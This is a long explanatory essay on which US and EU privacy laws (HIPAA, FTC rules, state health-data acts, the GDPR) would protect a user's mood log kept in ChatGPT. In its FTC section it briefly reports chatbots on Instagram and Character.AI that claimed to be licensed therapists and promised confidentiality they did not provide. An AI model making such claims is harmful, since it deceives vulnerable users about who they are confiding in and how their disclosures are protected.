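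Even specialists can mix up the names. The law firm Epstein Becker Green correctly distinguished the two products in an article on the January launches, but also wrote that several major hospitals were rolling out "ChatGPT Health" to their teams, apparently meaning the hospital version. Anthropic uses the name Claude for Healthcare for both organisations and individual subscribers, so a user can't tell from the name which rules apply to her. Organisations get connections to medical coding and insurance databases, while individual subscribers can link lab results and data from wearable devices.

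When a hospital is the customer, OpenAI's terms change through a contract called the healthcare addendum. Version 111124, which appears to date from November 2024, includes a business associate agreement. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise and a service for developers that doesn't save what they send, and OpenAI can add other services in writing.

| | Health in ChatGPT | Services under the healthcare addendum |
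|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the terms | Ruth | The hospital or clinic |
| Business associate agreement | No | Yes |
| What OpenAI may do with the information | Whatever its privacy notice allows, including improving models with some conversations, depending on her settings | Provide the service, manage its own business, and do what else the agreement and the law permit |
| Who handles a request for a copy | OpenAI, through its privacy portal | The hospital, because OpenAI forwards the request |
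| Who tells Ruth about a breach | OpenAI, where other laws require it | The hospital, once OpenAI has told it |

HHS's *Business Associates* explains that a covered entity can't hand over patient information for a contractor's independent purposes. OpenAI could therefore process a hospital's notes, but it would struggle to justify training its general models on them for its own benefit. A business associate can make de-identified copies for its own use only if its contract allows it. The addendum doesn't mention de-identification, but it does permit uses "otherwise permitted by applicable law", and lawyers could disagree about whether that is enough.

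An agreement doesn't make everything the hospital does with ChatGPT safe. Under the 2024 version of the agreement, staff may not send patient information through other companies' plugins or custom GPTs, or through shared links, unless OpenAI's compliance guide allows it. Only people with the required training and licences may use the answers in health care. A clinic that wanted Ruth to talk to the assistant directly would need to check whether this restriction allowed it.

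The addendum also caps OpenAI's total liability to the customer at $1 million or three times what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. A hospital that paid $500,000 a year could recover at most $1.5 million. If a breach affected 100,000 patients, that would be $15 per patient, and the hospital would have to cover any further costs. The cap doesn't limit government penalties, since HHS can act against business associates directly.

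OpenAI is expanding the clinical version of ChatGPT. In September 2026 it announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November it added agents that can operate other healthcare software (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). Ruth's information could therefore reach an OpenAI model through her hospital even if she never opened a chatbot, but HIPAA would apply to it there.

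### What HIPAA would add

If HIPAA covered Ruth's log, the holder would need her written permission to sell it or to use it for most marketing. EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) quotes an article saying that a hospital can't sell a patient's diagnosis to an advertiser, while OpenAI faces no such federal limit. OpenAI's promise not to sell users' personal data is voluntary.

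The same article claims that the other side in a lawsuit can subpoena ChatGPT data with far fewer hurdles. Under HIPAA, a lawyer who subpoenas a hospital without a judge's order must usually show that someone has tried to notify the patient or sought a court order to protect the records. OpenAI's promise to notify users may have a similar effect in practice, but it too is voluntary.

HIPAA also has a special rule for psychotherapy notes, but it doesn't cover a mood log that a user types into a chatbot. It applies only to notes in which a mental health professional records or analyses what a patient said in a counselling session, and which the professional keeps separate from the rest of the patient's record. The professional needs the patient's written authorisation for most disclosures of these notes, even to share them with another clinician treating the patient.

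Ruth's entries wouldn't qualify as psychotherapy notes, because she writes them herself and isn't recording a counselling session. The definition also excludes medication details and summaries of symptoms, which make up most of her log. Patients have no right under HIPAA to see their therapist's psychotherapy notes, but if Ruth's therapist copied the log into the ordinary medical record, the ordinary rules would apply and Ruth could ask for a copy.

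The security rules would require the holder to assess its risks in writing, control who can open electronic records and track who has done so. An organisation may currently use an alternative to encryption if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable for it, though HHS proposed in January 2025 to remove most of that flexibility. These duties might have prevented some of the open databases described earlier, whose owners had apparently not checked who could get in.

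After a breach, the holder must notify the people affected without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects more than 500 people in one state, the holder must also tell the news media. A business associate can take up to 60 days to tell the clinic, so in the worst case Ruth could wait about four months. The OpenAI addendum requires a "prompt" report to the customer, which should shorten the wait.

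### What HIPAA would still allow

HIPAA allows a lot of sharing without the patient's consent, most broadly for treatment, payment and "health care operations", which the eCFR defines to include quality improvement, staff training and much of an organisation's administration. Ruth's clinic could use her log to review its services, or send relevant details to her insurer to get paid, without asking her. It usually has to share only the minimum necessary, but that limit doesn't apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment.

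Providers may also disclose records to courts, police, public health authorities and people who can prevent a serious threat, under conditions that vary with the purpose. A warrant would let police obtain her clinic's copy, just as it would let them obtain her ChatGPT log. The psychotherapist privilege, where a court recognises it, protects her much better than HIPAA does.

A chatbot company can also change owners. The genetic testing company 23andMe alarmed many customers when it went bankrupt and offered their data for sale, according to The Record's report on ChatGPT Health. OpenAI reserves the right in its Health notice to disclose personal data in a business transaction. HIPAA would let a clinic sell its practice along with the patients' records, but only to a buyer that is or will become a covered entity, so the same duties would continue.

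If a clinic breaks HIPAA's rules, the law doesn't give Ruth a right to sue or to collect compensation. She can complain to HHS, normally within 180 days of learning about the problem, and the department may investigate, demand changes or impose a fine. State attorneys general can also sue. Ruth may have a claim under state law, and some state courts accept HIPAA's rules as evidence of how carefully a provider should have behaved.

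### Should HIPAA cover consumer chatbots?

Privacy advocates want binding rules because consumer companies now set their own, as Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked HHS to focus less on speeding up AI in clinical care and to promote protections for patients nationwide. EPIC, which published an earlier report on the subject called *Beyond HIPAA*, objects to more than the limits of what HIPAA covers.

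The companies reply that data can leave HIPAA and still be protected. OpenAI has never described ChatGPT Health as HIPAA compliant, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026) noted, but points to its extra encryption and privacy controls. The fullest defence is *The Higher Floor* by b.well, the company that connects medical records to the feature. It accepts that records leave HIPAA when a patient sends them to an independent app, but calls it a myth that the patient's protections must then be weak or changeable.

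The logic is sound as far as it goes. Other laws apply to apps, and a company can promise more than HIPAA requires. For example, Ruth can delete a ChatGPT conversation but can't make her clinic delete its chart. However, b.well has an obvious interest in the answer, and the evidence is against it on "changeable". OpenAI's July promise about training on health conversations lasted less than four months. A hospital can rewrite its privacy notice too, but it can't offer less protection than HIPAA requires.

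Adding chatbot companies to HIPAA's list of covered entities might disappoint the people who want that change. *The most honest health conversations* (2026), a blog post, argues that extending HIPAA as written wouldn't work because its drafters designed it for health plans, clearinghouses and providers. The post also calls for protecting the candour that leads people to tell a chatbot what they would never tell a doctor.

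If HIPAA covered chatbot companies, a company could argue that training a model on conversations like Ruth's counts as quality improvement, which HIPAA treats as part of "operations" and allows without consent. The company might lose that argument, but HIPAA wouldn't guarantee Ruth the choice she has today to refuse training by changing a setting. As with an AI privilege, lawmakers would also have to decide which parts of a general-purpose account to cover, since covering everything might mean treating a recipe as a medical record.

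Congress would have to make the change, because HHS couldn't do it alone. When HHS wrote the privacy rules, it told commenters that the statute limited its jurisdiction to health plans, clearinghouses and providers that use electronic transactions. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the passage.

A narrower law seems more promising. It could apply the parts of HIPAA that would help Ruth most, such as requiring written permission before anyone sells her information, to health information no matter who holds it. It could also preserve her ability to delete the log and refuse to let it be used for training. Washington state has already passed a law that bases its protections on the type of data.

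## Which American laws apply when HIPAA does not?

No single law applies where HIPAA does not. Larrauri and colleagues describe a patchwork of consumer protection law, a breach notification rule, state privacy laws and wiretapping statutes. For someone like Ruth, federal law mostly makes companies keep their promises. A few states give much stronger rights, so two people who type the same entry can have quite different protection depending on where they live.

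### What the Federal Trade Commission can do about a broken promise

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government's consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices by most companies, including those that sell chatbots.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. If OpenAI promised not to use a customer's connected medical records to choose her ads and then did so, the FTC could bring a case without relying on any health law.

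A practice can also be unfair even when the company has promised nothing. The FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm, that customers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that no benefit outweighs it. WilmerHale's *FTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Enforcement Action Against GoodRx* (2023) describes how the agency used this argument against GoodRx for targeting ads with health information without asking for explicit consent. The law firm saw the action as a sign that the FTC meant to build privacy standards case by case.

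The promises in a privacy notice carry legal weight. OpenAI can change them for information it collects in future, as it did in November, but applying a weaker promise to information it collected under a stronger one is riskier. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of renting out customers' details after promising not to. The agency also called it unfair to apply a revised policy to data the company already held. The same argument could apply if OpenAI relied on the new notice to train on health conversations that people had with ChatGPT between July and November 2026.

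The FTC's power is limited, though. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the FTC's main way of winning refunds in court. Ruth can't sue under Section 5 herself, so she would have to report the company and hope the agency acted.

### BetterHelp, GoodRx and Cerebral

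The FTC has used these powers against three companies whose customers told them about their health. All three settled, so the table lists the agency's allegations, not trial findings. The Cerebral figures come from HIT Consultant (2024) and Healthcare Dive.

| Company | What it promised | What it shared | What it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp, online counselling (2023) | To use health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling | Email addresses, IP addresses and health questionnaire information, with Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest | $7.8 million, for partial refunds |
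| GoodRx, prescription discounts and telehealth (2023) | Never to share health information with advertisers | Medications and health conditions, with Facebook, Google, Criteo and others | $1.5 million penalty |
| Cerebral, online mental health treatment (2024) | Safe and discreet care, and easy cancellation | Diagnoses and medication history, with LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok | Nearly $5.1 million in refunds, and $2 million of a $10 million penalty |

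BetterHelp's customers were in a position much like Ruth's. Before meeting a counsellor, they answered questions about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication. According to the FTC, BetterHelp then gave Facebook the email addresses of people who had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could show BetterHelp's ads to similar people. This helped bring in tens of thousands of paying customers. When journalists reported in 2020 that BetterHelp was sharing health information, the company denied it.

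The agency finalized the settlement later in 2023. About 800,000 customers were eligible for refunds averaging just under $10 each, compared with the $60 to $90 they had paid for a week of counselling.

GoodRx promised users that it would "never share personal or health information with advertisers", according to EPIC's *FTC Fines GoodRx $1.5 Million for Unauthorized Disclosure of Health Information* (2023). But in August 2019 it compiled lists of people who had bought particular drugs, including heart medication, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to show them health ads. The FTC counted more than 55 million visitors and users since 2017, so the $1.5 million penalty came to less than three cents a person.

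GoodRx had also displayed a seal reading "HIPAA Secure: Patient Data Protected", although HIPAA didn't apply to it, according to the Justice Department's *Digital Healthcare Platform Ordered to Pay Civil Penalties and Take Corrective Action*. A HIPAA badge on an app that Ruth downloads for herself is therefore weak evidence that HIPAA protects her data.

The FTC can also act where HIPAA does apply, as it did against Cerebral. The company had already reported its advertising trackers to the US health department as a HIPAA breach affecting about 3.2 million people. It had also mailed more than 6,000 patients postcards without envelopes, with wording that seemed to reveal their treatment. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Health Privacy Enforcement Action Against Telehealth Company Cerebral*, the FTC charged the company under Section 5 and two narrower laws, on addiction treatment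 and online subscriptions. Cerebral couldn't afford the full penalty, so the agency suspended $8 million of it.

The settlements stop all three companies from using health information for most advertising. BetterHelp and GoodRx also had to tell the recipients to delete the data. But both had let those recipients use it for their own research and to improve their advertising, and deleting it couldn't undo whatever the recipients had already learned.

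All three cases involved companies that sent data to outsiders. The FTC would have a harder case against a chatbot company that trains on conversations itself and describes this in its privacy notice. It would have to show that the notice was misleading, or that training on health conversations without explicit consent is unfair. The GoodRx case supports the second argument, but it concerned advertising.

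In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and Google's parent company, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Most of the questions were about harm to children and teenagers, but it also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The FTC can demand such answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

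*A Health Privacy 'Check-Up'* (Geoghegan and Winters, 2025) cites reporting by 404 Media on chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists and promised confidentiality they didn't provide, on services including Instagram and Character.AI. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into Meta and Character.AI over chatbots presented as mental health tools. States can act without waiting for the FTC because they have their own bans on deceptive practices.

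### Is a mood log a "personal health record"?

The FTC can also enforce a narrower rule that allows fines for a first offence. In 2009 Congress told the agency to write this rule, which covers breaches at companies that hold personal health records outside HIPAA. The agency first enforced it in 2023, against GoodRx, and then fined Premom, an ovulation-tracking app, $100,000.

The FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) amended the rule's definitions to clearly cover health apps and confirmed that a breach includes any disclosure the user didn't authorise. A company that sends users' health data to an advertiser without their authorisation therefore has to notify them, as it would after a hack. The amended definitions were still in the federal regulations in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes the regulations.

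Ruth's log has to pass five tests to count:

1. **It must be an electronic record of identifiable health information.** It is, because it lists her mood, sleep and medication and is attached to her account.
2. **A health care provider must have created or received it.** This seems to rule out a chatbot, but the FTC's definition includes any online service that provides a way to track medication, sleep or mental health. ChatGPT can do that, although nobody built it mainly for that purpose.
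3. **The product must be technically able to draw information from more than one source.** ChatGPT can connect to Apple Health and to email. It doesn't matter whether Ruth uses those connections, and only one of the sources has to supply health information.
4. **The record must be managed, shared and controlled by her or primarily for her.** She writes the log, reads it and can delete it, so it probably passes, though OpenAI also uses conversations for its own purposes.
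5. **The company must be a "vendor" of such records.** The FTC interprets this to mean that the product relates "more than tangentially" to health.

The third test can depend on a small technical detail. The FTC gives the example of a website where people log in, enter symptoms and receive possible diagnoses. The site doesn't hold personal health records if the user is the only source of information, but it does if it also collects the user's location automatically.

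The fifth test is the hardest for a general-purpose assistant. In the FTC's example, a shop whose app lists a customer's purchases, including a pregnancy test, isn't a vendor of health records, because the app is only tangentially about health. But the shop could become one if it promoted features more closely related to health.

An assistant with no health features resembles the first shop, since people bring up health themselves. OpenAI looks more like the second because it has promoted a health feature since January 2026, and that feature now works in any chat. Neither the FTC nor a court has decided whether that brings every ChatGPT conversation under the rule, so the lower rows of this table are estimates.

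| Where the mood log is | Is it a personal health record? |
|---|---|
| A depression app that can sync with a sleep monitor | Yes, this is one of the FTC's own examples |
| ChatGPT, with hospital records connected | Probably |
| An ordinary ChatGPT chat | Uncertain, but more likely than before 2026 |
| An assistant with no health features | Probably not |

The 2024 definitions may not last. Two of the five FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against them. They argued that because the law's definition of a health care provider begins with hospitals and medical professionals, the words that follow, "any other person furnishing health care services", must refer to similar providers. On the FTC's reading, they said, a developer becomes a health care provider just by offering an app.

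The dissenting commissioners also objected that "more than tangentially" appears in neither the law nor the text of the rule. They asked whether the rule would cover a petrol station with a loyalty app if it sold a painkiller, or only after it added cough medicine and pregnancy tests. The majority replied that reading the definition so narrowly would make its final words redundant. I expect the dissent to matter more now, as Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025.

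Ruth's log would probably fall outside the rule on the dissenters' reading, because she typed all of it and none came from a doctor or pharmacy. But they accepted that the old rule applied to GoodRx, which received prescription information from pharmacies. Connecting hospital records to ChatGPT would therefore strengthen her claim under either reading.

If the rule applied and a stranger obtained Ruth's log, OpenAI would have to tell her within 60 days what had happened and, if it knew, who had the data. The rule doesn't cover information that the company had encrypted to a federal standard, unless the intruder got the readable text. It doesn't limit whether OpenAI trains on the log or how long the company keeps it, but it can affect sharing, because the FTC doesn't accept that users have authorised sharing that a company mentions only deep in a long privacy policy.

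### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington's legislature passed a much broader law, the *Washington My Health My Data Act*, in 2023 after finding that residents expected HIPAA to protect information that it doesn't cover. The act has applied to most companies since 31 March 2024 and to small businesses since June 2024.

The act protects "consumer health data", meaning information that can reasonably be linked to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. The act gives examples including diagnoses, symptoms, psychological treatment and use of prescribed medication. Suppose Ruth lives in Seattle. Her entries would qualify even if she never typed her name, because an account, device number or IP address is enough to link them to her.

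The act also covers health information that a company works out from other data. *Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, explains that a record of someone buying toilet paper isn't health data, but that conclusions about the person's health drawn from their shopping can be. If OpenAI's software labelled Ruth as having insomnia because she asked about spreadsheets at four every morning, the act would protect that label, even though none of her messages mentioned sleep.

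Geoghegan and Winters describe data brokers (firms that trade in personal information) that sort people into groups such as those with a "likelihood of having anxiety". Some brokers treat buying plus-size clothing as a sign of depression risk.

#### Separate consents for separate uses

A company may collect health data only with consent, or as far as necessary to provide something the person has asked for. "Collect" includes inferring and processing the data. Sharing the data with another company requires separate consent, unless the requested service depends on the sharing.

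Selling the data requires a signed document that names the buyer, states the purpose and expires after a year. The company can't refuse to serve someone who won't sign. Consent of any kind has to be a clear, voluntary action, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count.

The table applies these rules to an entry that Ruth types in Seattle. No court has yet tested most of these answers on a chatbot.

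| What the company does with the entry | What the act seems to require |
|---|---|
| Reads it and replies | No consent, because she asked for a reply |
| Trains a model on it | Consent beforehand, unless the copy is properly de-identified |
| Uses it to choose ads | Consent beforehand |
| Sends it to a contractor for review | A contract that limits the contractor to the company's instructions and to purposes she was told about |
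| Gives it to a marketing partner | A separate consent to sharing |
| Sells it | A signed authorisation that names the buyer |
| Checks it for fraud or other illegal activity | No consent, but the company must be able to prove that the exemption applies |

ChatGPT's default training setting is hard to reconcile with the second row. The act doesn't cover de-identified data, so OpenAI could answer that it removes identifying details before training. But data counts as de-identified only if nobody could reasonably link it to a person or use it to infer anything about them, and the company must publicly promise not to try. A three-month mood log might well fail that test, given how often AI agents identified people from masked interviews.

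The last row also leaves a gap. A company can look for threats to kill someone without consent because those threats are illegal, but suicidal thoughts aren't, so a company that scans for them would have to show that the scanning is a necessary part of the service or get the user's consent. A privacy law that discouraged those checks would have a bad result, and a court might well accept that they are part of running a chatbot safely.

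#### Deletion

If Ruth asks a company to delete her health data, the company normally has 45 days to do so, which it can extend once by another 45. It has up to six months to clear archives and backups. It must also pass her request on to every contractor and other company that received the data, and they must delete it too. She can ask for a list of the companies that received it.

OpenAI's usual 30-day deletion is faster, but the company makes exceptions that the act doesn't clearly allow. The act lets a company keep and use data to deal with security incidents, fraud and illegal activity, but it has no similar exception for improving a product. As with training, whether OpenAI could keep a stripped copy of Ruth's log would depend on whether that copy was really de-identified. The act doesn't specify how a deletion request applies to a model that has already learned from the data.

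#### Who can use the act, and who can sue

The act protects Washington residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington. Because "collect" includes processing, Privacy Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) argues that the act could cover people elsewhere whose data passes through the state's many data centres. If Ruth lived in Ohio, she might be covered, but she could not easily find out where a server had handled her chat.

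The act applies to companies of any size but does not cover information that HIPAA already protects. It also excludes people acting as employees, so it may not protect someone who keeps a personal log in a work account.

A violation of the act counts as an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so both the attorney general and private individuals can sue. This makes the act a much bigger threat to companies than most state privacy laws. But individuals have to show an injury to their "business or property". If a company shared Ruth's log without her consent, her distress wouldn't be enough, though money she spent because of the company's conduct might be. If she won, a court could triple her damages, up to $25,000, and order the company to pay her lawyer.

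The first known private lawsuit under the act, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data collected through software inside other companies' apps, not anything people had typed.

### Nevada, California and Utah

Three other states protect part of what Washington protects.

| Law | Would it cover Ruth's log in ordinary ChatGPT? | Can she sue? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, My Health My Data Act | Very probably | Yes, if she lost money or property |
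| Nevada, health data law of 2023 | Only if the company uses the log to identify her state of health | No |
| California, Confidentiality of Medical Information Act | Probably not, though a dedicated mental health app would be covered | Yes, for $1,000 without proving harm if the company negligently released the data |
| California, Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, but one important right may not apply | Only after certain data breaches |
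| Utah, mental health chatbot law of 2025 | Probably not, unless people could reasonably take ChatGPT for a mental health service | No |

Nevada copied much of Washington's law, including the requirement for separate consent to collect and to share health data. But Nevada's law defines consumer health data as information that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A company could argue that it only stores Ruth's entries and replies to them, and never uses them to assess how ill she is. Only the state can enforce Nevada's law.

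California's medical confidentiality act treats some apps as health care providers. Since 2023 these have included digital services that collect mental health information and market themselves as facilitating mental health services. An app sold as a therapist would fit that description, but ChatGPT as a whole doesn't. The act also covers software designed to hold medical information so that a person can manage it. Ruth would therefore have a better argument that the act applies if she used ChatGPT's health feature.

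Utah's law is the only one of these written specifically for chatbots. A company that runs a mental health chatbot can't sell or share what a Utah user types or any health information that identifies the user. The main exceptions let it pass information to a health care provider with the user's consent, to the user's health plan at their request, or to a contractor that the chatbot needs to function. The company also can't use what people type to choose which ads they see, except ads for the chatbot itself. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation.

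These rules cover a product if its developer presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. There is some room for argument about whether they cover ChatGPT, because many people use it for these purposes.

California's wiretapping law can also apply. In August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken it by collecting information from users of Flo, a period-tracking app. The law would become relevant to Ruth's chat with OpenAI if another company's tracker recorded what she typed. An ordinary chat is different, because she means OpenAI to receive her message.

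#### Why one sentence in OpenAI's privacy policy matters

OpenAI states in its US privacy policy that it doesn't process sensitive personal data to infer characteristics about people, and this statement has a legal effect.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive information, which includes health information that the business collects and analyses. The right applies only if the business collects or processes that information to infer characteristics about the person. If OpenAI's statement is accurate, Ruth can't use this right to restrict what the company does with her log, but she can still ask it to delete the log.

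Whether the statement is accurate depends on what counts as inferring and why the company does it. Storing "Ruth takes 100 mg" only repeats what she typed. A memory summary describing her as anxious about work would go further, as does software that estimates whether a user is in severe distress. OpenAI could reply that it does these things to answer her better or keep her safe, and California's rules allow some uses of sensitive data for such purposes. Personalised ads are harder to explain that way, if health conversations influence them at all.

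The same sentence would help OpenAI in Nevada, where the definition depends on how the company uses the data. It would help much less in Washington, because an entry that lists a drug dose reveals something about Ruth's health without any inference. If the sentence were false, the FTC could treat it as deceptive.

### Laws against AI therapy are mostly about something else

Several states have restricted AI therapy since 2025, but their laws mostly regulate who may offer therapy rather than protect what people tell a chatbot.

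Illinois bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but can't leave treatment decisions or therapeutic conversations to it. The fine is up to $10,000 for each violation. Nevada bans companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental health care, and from offering one programmed to do what a licensed professional does. Fines in Nevada can reach $15,000.

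Neither law would give Ruth a right to delete her log or stop a company from training on it. Illinois requires therapists to keep their records and conversations with clients confidential, but that requirement doesn't cover a general-purpose assistant. If a banned therapy app left Illinois, it could still keep its database of past conversations. Some of its users might switch to an ordinary chatbot with no better privacy, though I know of no study that has measured this.

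On 10 November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. "Ban" is a loose description, since even the Illinois and Nevada laws prohibit different things.

By the end of 2025, three states had passed rules specifically for consumer health data outside HIPAA: Washington, Nevada and Connecticut. Connecticut added its rules to its general privacy law. Nineteen states, including Connecticut, had a general privacy law by then, and most of these laws require consent before a company uses sensitive data such as a diagnosis.

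Among the states that restrict AI therapy, only Nevada has a law specific to health data. Colorado, Rhode Island and Tennessee have general privacy laws, while Illinois, Maine and Vermont had neither kind of law at the end of 2025. A person in Illinois may therefore be unable to get an AI therapist and still have fewer rights over her mood log than someone in Washington, where AI therapy is legal.

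Geoghegan and Winters recommend a third approach, modeled on Maryland's general privacy law. The law limits companies to the data they need for a specific purpose and bans the sale of sensitive data even if the person agrees. This puts less of the burden on Ruth, who would otherwise have to understand and answer a series of consent requests.

### What Congress has proposed

Federal bills would narrow these differences, but Congress has been slow to act. According to Healthcare Brew, states have written most of the rules on health AI, while the federal government has largely issued nonbinding recommendations.

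Two Senate bills from 2025 would affect a mood log directly:

- **The Health Information Privacy Reform Act**, which Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in November 2025, would have the health department write privacy, security and breach rules for health information held by companies outside HIPAA. This resembles the narrower law suggested earlier.
- **The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act**, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025, would let people sue companies that use their personal data, including for AI training, without express consent. Ruth wouldn't need to show that her log was health information.

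Neither had become law by June 2026, when lawmakers made a more specific proposal to ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*. OpenAI already promises not to sell users' data to advertisers, so a ban on sales would change little for Ruth unless it also covered sharing and training. A sales ban would matter more for small apps and data brokers.

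The American Medical Association wrote to Congress in April 2026 asking for more disclosure, oversight and security for health chatbots. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Healthcare Brew that the current versions probably carry more risks than benefits.

Since November 2025, Apple's own guidelines have required app developers to get explicit permission before sharing users' data with another company's AI. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, responded by adding a notice that OpenAI and Anthropic may receive users' messages, with a box for users to tick. Its earlier policy mentioned outside partners but did not name those two. Apple's rule helps people who use wrappers and therapy apps on an iPhone, but not Ruth, who sends her entries straight to OpenAI.

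## How does the GDPR treat a mood log?

If Ruth lived in Dublin, one law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would cover her log no matter who held it. Since May 2018 it has applied to clinics, employers and chatbot companies, including foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe. It also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU make up the European Economic Area (EEA). Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR applies whether or not OpenAI is a health provider. The man in Kwesi's study who thought one law should protect health information everywhere was describing something close to the GDPR.

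Lawyers still disagree about which of Ruth's messages count as health data and whether a company may train on those messages without asking her.

### When a message becomes health data

The GDPR defines health data as personal data "related to the physical or mental health" of a person that reveals something about their health status. According to an introductory passage, the information can concern the past, present or future and can come from any source. Ruth's entries can therefore count as health data even though she typed them herself and no doctor saw them.

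Article 9 prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with data, including storing it. The ban also protects information about religion, sexual orientation, political opinions and a few other subjects, which together with health data are called special category data.

Ruth seldom names an illness, so a lot depends on whether the ban covers facts that a reader could only infer. The EU's Court of Justice has taken a broad view in three cases:

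- **C-184/20 (2022).** A Lithuanian anti-corruption law made certain officials declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. They included the name of the person's spouse or partner, from which a reader could often infer sexual orientation. The court ruled that publishing the name was processing special category data, though it revealed the sensitive fact only indirectly.
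- **C-252/21 (2023).** Meta collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. The court held that the ban applies if such data can reveal something sensitive, even if the conclusion is wrong and even if the company wasn't looking for it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that point, one sensitive item is enough to bring the whole set under the ban.
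- **C-21/23 (2024).** A German pharmacist sold medicines on Amazon that only pharmacies may sell but that don't need a prescription. The court treated the customers' order details as health data, although some people were probably buying for someone else.

The third ruling went against the advice of the court's Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, who thought such an order revealed too little about the customer's health. His opinion isn't binding, but it shows that a careful lawyer could reach the opposite conclusion.

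No court has applied these rulings to a mood log, so the middle rows of this table are estimates.

| Message | Is it health data? |
|---|---|
| "Bad day at work" | Almost certainly not by itself. It is still personal data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply. |
| "4/10, five hours, he moved my deadline again" | Uncertain for one entry, but probably yes for three months of them, because a pattern of low moods and short nights suggests an illness. |
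| "Took my antidepressant, still awake at three" | Yes, very probably. If ordering a non-prescription medicine counts, a note about taking a prescribed one should too. |
| "My psychiatrist says it's bipolar disorder" | Yes. |

On the broadest reading, a message is sensitive if software could infer something about the writer's health from it. That would cover nearly every emotional conversation, judging by how often a model could guess at a mental health condition in Wang and colleagues' test. Many companies prefer a narrower reading, in which data is sensitive only if the company makes that inference or the context makes it obvious. They argue that otherwise a supermarket would need special permission to store a receipt for gluten-free bread.

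The broad reading fits the judgments better, because the court said in 2023 that the company's purpose doesn't matter. But the supermarket objection is fair, and the court has not yet said how weak a clue can be and still count. In 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, considered settling the matter by limiting the ban to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. The limit appeared in a leaked draft, but the Commission dropped it before publishing its proposal.

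### Why a company needs two permissions

A company needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 to process any personal data. The three that matter most here are the user's consent, a contract that the company can't perform without the data, and "legitimate interests". The last lets a company process data for its own aims, such as improving a product, unless the user's interests outweigh them.

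Article 9 bans processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, so the company needs an exception as well as an ordinary legal ground. Neither a contract nor legitimate interests is one of those exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, repeats this double requirement in its guidelines on web scraping, the automated copying of websites (EDPB, 2026).

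Most of the ten exceptions fit a consumer chatbot badly:

- A company may use data that a person has "manifestly made public". A private chat isn't public, and people who posted to Meta's Discover feed by mistake didn't clearly choose to publish.
- Health services may use the data for treatment, under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy. This helps Ruth's clinic but not OpenAI.
- Anyone may use the data to save a life if the person is physically or legally unable to consent. An unconscious patient qualifies, but an adult who is typing usually doesn't.
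- Research and important public interests can justify the use, but generally only on the basis of an EU or national law.

That leaves explicit consent. Ordinary consent already has to be free, specific, informed and given through a clear action. For explicit consent, the EDPB also expects an express statement. Its guidance gives the example of an airline that needs to know about disabled passengers' conditions to help them. The contract isn't enough, so the airline has to ask each passenger to agree to that use of their health information.

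OpenAI could get Ruth's explicit consent to training with a screen that reads "I agree that OpenAI may use what I write about my health to train its models" and has equally prominent yes and no buttons. Withdrawing consent would have to be as easy as giving it. The "Improve the model for everyone" setting doesn't meet the standard for explicit consent, because it is on by default, and the Court of Justice decided in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't show consent.

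A company could argue that Ruth consents by typing her dose into a chatbot, since she wants it to read the message. That argument is reasonable for using the message to reply, even if it falls short of the express statement the EDPB expects. It doesn't work for using the message to train a model, because wanting a reply doesn't mean she agrees to that.

### What OpenAI says its permission is

OpenAI's European privacy policy, updated in August 2026, lists a legal ground for each use of personal data. The last column of this table, which is not from the policy, gives the exception that seems to fit best if the message contains health data.

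| What OpenAI does with a message | Ground in its policy | Article 9 exception it would probably need |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to it | Contract | Explicit consent |
| Trains models on it, if the setting is on | Legitimate interests | Explicit consent |
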